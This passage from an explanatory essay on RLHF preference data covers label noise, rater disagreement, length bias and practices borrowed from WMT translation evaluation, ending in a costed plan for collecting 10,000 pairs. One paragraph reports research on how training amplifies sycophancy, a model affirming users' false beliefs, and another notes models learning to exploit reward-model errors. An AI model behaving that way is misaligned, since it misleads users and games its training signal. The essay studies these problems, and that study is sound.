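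When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of raters would change some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes. Still, the result shows that the majority verdict on a prompt can depend on which raters are chosen.

### What random errors do to the rewards

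Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that raters prefer response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards, r_A − r_B. Training works backward from the labels to the rewards. If a share p of raters prefer A, the gap that fits is

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

A preference of 90% therefore gives a gap of 2.20.

Now suppose that a share e of the labels are flipped at random. A label favors A if the rater preferred A and the label is correct, with probability (1 − e)p, or if the rater preferred B and the label is flipped, with probability e(1 − p). The observed preference is the sum of the two:

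observed preference = e + (1 − 2e)p

The table shows the effect when 20% of labels are flipped.

| True preference for A | True reward gap | Observed preference | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

A still comes out ahead in every row where it should, as it would for any flip rate e below one-half. But the reward gaps shrink, and the largest shrink most. With 20% of labels flipped, the observed preference can't exceed 80%, so no gap fitted to a single pair can exceed 1.39. This makes it harder for the reward model to tell a poor response from a terrible one.

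The smaller gaps also take more data to detect. If each label is flipped with probability e, the number of labels needed to compare closely matched responses rises by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2e)². The same factor applies to WMT's raters if each is wrong with probability e. It is 2.8 when 20% of labels are flipped, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. A dataset may therefore remain useful at a moderate error rate but deteriorate quickly as the rate rises further.

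If a developer knows e, the shrinkage can be corrected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Training normally minimizes a loss, a number that is high when the model disagrees with the label. The corrected loss is

((1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2e)

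Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss the correct labels would have given.

The error rate e is hard to estimate because an observed preference of 74% could be a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped, or a real 74% preference with no errors. According to the guide, error rates of 5% to 20% cover most real datasets. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites a range of 19% to 37% for crowd workers, but its definition of error can include any disagreement with an expert, so some of those errors may be differences in taste.

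### Shared biases

A bias that many raters share can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 on the reward scale, so 62% of raters would prefer it on quality alone. B is longer, and the raters' preference for length adds 1.0 to its score. A then trails B by 0.5, and only 38% of raters prefer A. More labels from the same raters would not correct this.

Length is the best-documented example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters choose longer responses disproportionately often, that training greatly amplifies this tendency, and that controlling for length substantially changes model rankings. But raters in *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, tended to favor the longer response when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

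The preference for longer responses is partly legitimate, because a longer response may contain more of what the user needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two methods of reducing reward models' reliance on length also made them less accurate. On prompts where raters had good reason to want a longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. Raters also differ over length, as the MultiPref disputes show, so a reward model that learns the average preference may give longer answers to people who wanted short ones.

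A biased WMT ranking could put the wrong system first but did not change the systems, whereas a biased reward model is used to train the language model, which learns to produce whatever the reward model scores too highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers biases that depend on a rater's state while working, and gives the example of a shift in preference from 50% to 53%. That shift adds only 0.12 to the reward gap, but training can make the bias more visible in the language model's responses.

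*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the same process for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. If responses that agree with the user receive higher rewards on average than other responses, training pushes the model toward agreement. The researchers found that such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and changed the model's behavior in every configuration they considered.

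### Experiments with wrong labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets to test how much random error reward models can tolerate. They trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters and measured their accuracy, meaning how often each model gave the preferred response the higher score. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

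Shen and colleagues are too generous in describing performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. Guessing is right half the time, so a model whose best accuracy was 65% would keep 77% of that accuracy by guessing. The lowest result, a 7-billion-parameter model that kept 79% of its best accuracy, could therefore be a serious loss. The models' predicted preferences also moved toward 50% as errors increased, as expected from the calculation above.

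*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same combination in a small language model trained by DPO on 800 pairs. Wrong labels clearly reduced the reward gaps when they made up 20% or more of the data, but the changes in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay the same despite a loss of information about how much better that response is.

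Gao and colleagues tested the trained language model. They treated a large reward model's scores as correct, corrupted the preferences derived from those scores, and used them to train a smaller model with DPO to summarize posts or continue conversations. They then measured how often its outputs beat those of the same model before DPO training.

Below 30% noise, each additional ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm when the labels were completely random. The larger drop above 40% matches the steep rise in data needed as e approaches one-half.

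Gao and colleagues tried three types of noise and found that they did similar harm at the same noise rate. In one type, every label was equally likely to be flipped. In the other two, errors were more common when the two responses were similar in quality. None consistently favored a particular kind of response, so the results don't show what effect shared biases would have.

Errors on close pairs also appear in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which sampled 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model. About a third differed from the noiseless labels, yet the scaling trend found without noise persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. Noise from real raters may do more harm, because the simulated errors followed the pattern that Bradley–Terry training assumes.

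Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, came closer to testing a shared bias. They flipped labels at random in one test and by length in another, so that the data favored shorter responses. When at least 20% of labels were flipped by length, Dr. DPO, which is designed to withstand noisy labels but treats errors as random, did worse than ordinary DPO.

Cho and colleagues' own method did best in both tests. It gives less weight to a pair if a small change to the model would sharply reduce the gap between the two responses. But a further test, with 20% random flips and a larger model, gives less reason to call it robust, because its score on a chat benchmark fell slightly more than that of SimPO, a standard alternative. The new method fell from 35.7 to 27.8 but stayed ahead of SimPO, which fell from 32.1 to 25.1.

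### Disagreement as information

If disagreement reflects real differences between people, a reward model should learn where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models do this by training Bradley–Terry models on either the majority label for each pair or all the individual labels. Both versions scored one response above the other by about as much on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

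One reason is that a single reward per response cannot represent a split among raters. Equal rewards for two responses could mean that everyone finds them equally good, or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that gives each response an average reward and a variance, which is larger when people are likely to disagree about the response's value.

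The table shows how often each model matched individual raters' choices and how well it detected strongly disputed pairs. The detection score is the chance that the model rates a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random pair on which raters agreed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
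| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The new model detected disputes better without losing accuracy, but scores of 0.615 and 0.582 are still modest. A developer who used it to remove disputed pairs would also remove many that raters agreed on. Zhang and colleagues also trained another model to predict how raters' five-point helpfulness scores would be distributed, and used it to find divisive prompts in a benchmark. These results don't show whether either model would help train a better language model.

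*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) goes further in treating disagreement as information by training a group of reward models to reproduce the share of people who prefer each response. If 60% prefer response A, the group should predict 60%, and a confident prediction of A counts as an error even though most people prefer A. This preserves minority views but also careless labels, since the share includes every label regardless of why the rater gave it.

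### Disagreement as error

Huang and colleagues take the opposite approach and assume that each pair has a true preference, which raters report with varying reliability. Their method estimates the true preferences from the labels, then estimates how often each rater reports them correctly. It repeats these two steps, using the reliability estimates to improve the estimated preferences, until the estimates stabilize. They describe the true preference as a statistical summary and do not claim that every request has one objectively correct answer.

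One method discards pairs it classifies as ties and gives disputed pairs less weight in training. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51. In the MultiPref dataset, the method classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the method raised the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama model from 43.7% to 46.6%. Simply dropping the pairs that raters said they were least confident about raised it to 45.2%, about half the gain. For a Qwen model, the full method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%, though it improved other results.

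The gains may come less from identifying reliable people than the method's design implies. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all judgments in the same list position as if one person had made them. The method still improved most results, possibly because it removed close pairs. When the method does identify individuals, someone with consistent but unusual tastes can look unreliable. Graham and colleagues raised a similar objection when WMT filtered its workers by their agreement with researchers.

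Other experiments support removing doubtful pairs. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a reward model trained only on pairs that the researchers classed as robust produced a better language model than one trained on the full dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs whose labels conflicted with a separate reward model's rankings, and scores improved on almost all benchmarks. But some of those labels came from an AI model, so this result is weaker evidence about human disagreement.

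Benchmarks may also favor language models trained to satisfy the majority. Arena-Hard uses an AI model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that, with Arena-Hard's judging prompt, the judge named a winner for 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs, about the same as for pairs on which raters agreed. When raters were divided over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model trained this way can therefore do well on the benchmark even if it serves other users badly.

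Some researchers try to separate errors from real disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that contradict the recorded preference but keeps differences in degree. For example, if the preferred response is "good", one rater may call the other response "normal" and another may call it "bad". The rule keeps both labels because the raters agree on the order. It doesn't help with the disputes Zhang and colleagues studied, in which raters preferred opposite responses.

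## Which of WMT's practices should collectors of preference data copy?

Once a preference dataset is finished, it is hard to tell a careless label from an unusual opinion. WMT's organizers could investigate their raters because they had planned ahead, repeating some items and giving others to several people. Collectors of preference data can plan ahead too, but some of WMT's practices need changes first, and a few would do harm.

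### Hidden repeats

By having raters repeat judgments, WMT learned that much of the disagreement among them came from individual raters' inconsistency. Few preference datasets allow the same calculation. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used ones rarely have the same person judge the same output twice. They found some repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One rater had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

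*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) included planned repeat comparisons. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. In each pair, only one response could draw on personal information about the participant. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 of the comparisons.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
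| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

If people have a fixed preference for every pair and make independent mistakes, 68% agreement means 20% of their labels are wrong (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Repeats can therefore give a rough estimate of the error rate that the corrected DPO loss needs. The 20% figure is based on only ten people, and a switch to "about the same" counts as a contradiction.

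The researchers decided that "slightly better" labels were too inconsistent, so they kept the 291 "much better" labels and discarded 382 weaker ones. But with so few repeats, the gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. By the same calculation, about 71% of the weaker labels would be right, so a reward model could still learn from them. The researchers' own reward model predicted 72.8% of preferences correctly, but they tested it only on clear preferences, so that result doesn't show whether discarding the others helped.

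Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare repeats with the more usual method of having an expert check a rater's work. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. Two labels from the same rater then match with probability

agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the chance that even a careful rater's second answer is no better than a guess. If δ is zero, a careful rater always gives the same answer, and someone who guesses on 20% of pairs does so 90% of the time.

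An expert's label is less informative because careful people can disagree. If 70% of people prefer one response in each pair, a careful rater will match a careful expert only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. Liu and colleagues used preference probabilities from four datasets and estimated that, for three of them, even an ideal test would need an expert to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater.

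Their case for repeats assumes that δ is small. If the participants in the memory study were all careful, their 68% agreement implies a δ of 0.64. With a δ of zero, 16 repeats give an 80% chance of catching at least one contradiction from someone who guesses on 20% of pairs. With a δ of 0.64, it takes about 1,000 repeats to have the same chance of detecting that person while keeping the risk of wrongly accusing a careful rater at 5%. A few repeats per person can measure the consistency of a whole group, but they are a poor basis for dismissing an individual rater.

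Comparing individual raters also requires a correction for ties. Bojar and colleagues point out that a rater who often declares ties will agree with themselves more often by chance. Suppose two raters each repeat 80% of their answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.41 for the rater who calls 80% of pairs equal and 0.66 for the rater who calls only 10% equal.

Collectors should also swap the two responses when they repeat a pair. Otherwise, someone who always picks the response on the left will look perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) swapped the responses in a study where people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a lenient test, and similarity ratings may be more stable than preferences.

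Swapping the order of the responses won't expose a rater who always picks the longer one. Liu and colleagues suggest linking pay to measured quality, but if quality is measured by consistency, this could encourage raters to adopt simple rules like that one.

### Deliberately worsened responses

Direct assessment tested raters by checking whether they gave lower scores to damaged translations. Collectors of preference data can pair a response with a damaged copy and check whether the rater chooses the original. If raters must choose the original in at least 15 of 20 such pairs, someone who picks at random will pass about 2% of the time, and someone who notices the damage in 90% of pairs will pass about 99%.

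If collectors made the damaged copies by deleting words, as Graham and colleagues did, a rater who always chose the longer response would get every control right. It would be better to make a correct number wrong or break a working line of code without changing the length, and to make some damaged copies longer than the originals.

Existing studies use other kinds of controls. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026), a study of images that show how clothes would look on a person, gave each rater 50 tasks, five of which had obvious answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or abnormal behavior.

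Controls like these catch raters who aren't paying attention, but they don't show whether a rater can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Deliberately worsened responses could test that if the flaws were subtle enough. It is unclear how much either kind of control improves a reward model. Controls also take more work than repeats, because someone has to write and check them, and the labels they produce don't measure real preferences.

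### Filtering raters

The try-on study also removed raters who disagreed with the majority in more than 60% of cases or gave the same answer in more than 80% of tasks. Together with the obvious controls, these rules cut the data from 1,149,144 judgments to 480,412. The researchers then discarded sets of questions with low agreement among the remaining raters. Average agreement rose from an alpha of 0.286 to 0.550, but removing raters and questions with low agreement was bound to raise it.

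WMT's 2013 filter had a similar weakness, but the harm can be greater in preference data. Suppose 70% of raters want detailed answers, 30% want brief ones, and all of them choose consistently. Two raters picked at random will agree 58% of the time. If the collector removes the minority, agreement rises to 100%, but the removed raters made no mistakes, and the reward model never learns that some users want brief answers.

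Filtering by self-consistency can also change which opinions remain. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Keeping only those raters would raise the average harm score. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because someone who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and also has the highest possible average. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model.

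Collectors have good reason to remove a rater who fails control items with clear answers. Disagreeing with the majority is not enough reason to remove someone, and a rater may be inconsistent only because they received difficult pairs.

Checks for carelessness will not detect a bias that most raters share. Raters who all prefer padded answers can still pass every control item about factual errors and make the same choices when they see a comparison again. To measure this bias, a collector could pair some responses with longer copies that add only repetition. The results would describe the raters as a group and would not be grounds for rejecting anyone.

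### Ties and strength of preference

WMT's tie option is worth copying, since its trouble with ties came mostly from how it scored them. Without a tie option, people have to guess when two responses seem equally good, and their guesses look like real preferences. In the memory study, 18% of the judgments that passed the quality checks were ties.

Developers have sometimes collected more detail than they used. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 asked raters to choose among four strengths of preference, then treated the two strongest as the same and discarded the other two.

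Liu and colleagues tested the value of finer labels by simulation. They used a large reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer each response, then generated labels from those probabilities. If a response has an 80% chance of being preferred, it wins 80% of the time and loses 20% under two-level labels. Under three-level labels, it wins 60% of the time and ties 40%. If a tie counts as half a win, both kinds of label average 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 with two levels to 0.06 with three. The researchers trained two small reward models on each kind of label and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

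| Training labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Better, equal or worse | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding ties raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, while going from three levels to five added less than one point. On test pairs from the training dataset, all four kinds of labels performed within half a point of one another. The gain may be smaller with human labels, because the simulation guarantees that its labels average out to the right probability.

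The researchers also varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs the same. When 25% to 75% of the pairs were ties, RewardBench accuracy stayed within two points of the result without ties, but it fell to 50% or below when every pair was a tie. These results show no consistent gain from ties, although Liu and colleagues say that a certain proportion improves training. The results suggest that a tie can be about as useful as a label that names a winner, so collectors have good reason to keep ties.

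Training on ties needs only a small change to the usual loss:

loss = −z log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − z) log σ(r₂ − r₁)

Here σ converts a reward gap into a probability, and z is 1 if response 1 won, 0 if response 2 won and 0.5 for a tie. Training on a tie pulls the two rewards together. Another option is to predict ties directly. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for video, does this because models trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss often give tied pairs a sizeable reward gap.

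Evidence from ties labeled by humans is harder to find. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of such data as a limitation. The evidence for strength labels is better, since weighting the human labels in HelpSteer2 by strength produced a more accurate reward model.

Asking raters how sure they are may help in a similar way. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three people judged each of 150 pairs and rated their own confidence. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the rest. Either question adds little work, but raters may not all interpret the options the same way. Liu and colleagues propose telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This defines the label precisely, but it asks raters to predict other people's preferences rather than report their own.

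### Several labels for some pairs

Collectors of preference data can measure rater agreement by giving a random sample of pairs to several people, and spend the rest of the budget on new pairs. *TaP* (2025) found human agreement of close to 80% on 300 random pairs. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

The sample was also used to check the dataset's main labels, which came from language models. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but this doesn't prove their labels were better, because the models may share biases.

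If collectors keep every label, later researchers can decide what to do with the pairs that raters dispute. Deleting those pairs removes some errors, but it also hides real differences between users. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because raters could not reach a consensus, and Wang and colleagues dropped the most disputed pairs from HelpSteer2.

### An even spread of models and prompts

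WMT's practice of standardizing each rater's scores doesn't carry over to plain choices between two responses. If a collector coded the left-hand response as +1 and the right-hand one as −1, a rater's average would show only how often they chose the left. With a strength scale, the collector could adjust for raters who say "much better" too readily, but only if all the raters had seen similar pairs.

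Spreading each model's responses evenly across raters is useful even without standardization. In the memory study, under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the response that could use personal information in 48.1% of pairs written by Claude Opus 5 and 30.7% of those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rater who saw mostly Gemini pairs would seem to dislike personalization more than other raters do. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing the model at random for each query.

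Collectors should also divide the prompts in each subject among several raters. If one person labels every medical prompt, the reward model will learn that person's taste as the standard for medicine. Software can assign general prompts at random for almost nothing, but specialist prompts are more expensive because the collector has to recruit several experts in each subject. It is unclear how dividing prompts this way affects reward-model accuracy.

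### Releasing individual judgments

WMT published its raters' individual judgments, and outsiders used them to find faults. Bojar and colleagues relied on them to criticize how WMT scored ties. They also examined a smaller task in which people corrected translations without seeing the source. CU-BOJAR appeared to win the Czech–English part of this task because 60% of its corrected translations were acceptable. The underlying data showed that this was three out of five. CMU had five acceptable translations out of 30, yet the two systems were level in the much larger ranking task.

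Rater identifiers have been useful in preference datasets for the same reason. Ghafouri and colleagues used them in PRISM and PluriHarms to look for contradictions in individual raters' answers. HelpSteer2 has no rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues could not judge its raters individually.

High reward-model scores can't replace these records. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 human-labeled samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and trained reward models that scored 82.4% on the RM-Bench benchmark. A score like this can show that a dataset is useful, but not which collection practices made it useful.

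A good release gives each rater a random code and records every answer, its date and the order of the two responses. It also marks repeated and control items. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since a long list of one person's choices can reveal their opinions, and prompts from their own chats can reveal who they are.

### A plan for 10,000 pairs

Suppose a collector has 10,000 pairs and 50 raters. The plan below uses 14,000 labels.

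| Purpose | Labels | Labels per rater |
|---|---|---|
| One label for every pair | 10,000 | 200 |
| Overlap: two more labels for 1,000 random pairs | 2,000 | 40 |
| Repeats | 1,000 | 20 |
| Controls | 1,000 | 20 |
| Total | 14,000 | 280 |

Raters choose one of five options, ranging from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. The software spreads models and prompts evenly and randomizes which response appears on the left.

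Three different people label each of the 1,000 overlap pairs, which gives agreement between raters a margin of error of about three points. Each rater sees 20 of these pairs again at least three days later, with the responses swapped. Because the repeats come from the same pairs, self-consistency can be compared with agreement between raters. The margin for self-consistency is about three points across all raters but about 20 points for a single rater, so the collector shouldn't dismiss anyone for a low self-consistency score.

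The controls are 100 pairs in which one response was deliberately made worse, and ten raters see each pair. If most raters fail the same control, the control is probably faulty. Otherwise, the collector replaces any rater who gets fewer than 15 of 20 controls right. To check whether raters share a preference for length, the collector could add 50 pairs that differ only in padding and have four people label each, for another 200 labels.

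At the memory study's pay of $14 an hour, and assuming three minutes per label, the basic plan costs $9,800, compared with $7,000 for one label per pair. Some labels will also need replacing. If the collector loses the same share as the memory study did, it will have to collect about 16,600 labels to get 14,000 usable ones, at a cost of about $11,600.

If raters repeat their own choices 70% of the time and agree with one another 68% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves, and clearer instructions or more labels per pair may help. If the figures are 85% and 60%, raters have different preferences, and a majority vote would hide that.

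The collector can also use the overlap pairs to test whether filtering helps. The collector trains one reward model on all the labels for the other 9,000 pairs, and a second without the labels from the least consistent raters or without the "slightly better" labels. Both models predict the individual labels on the 1,000 overlap pairs. The test must include the disputed pairs, because removing them would favor the model trained on filtered data.
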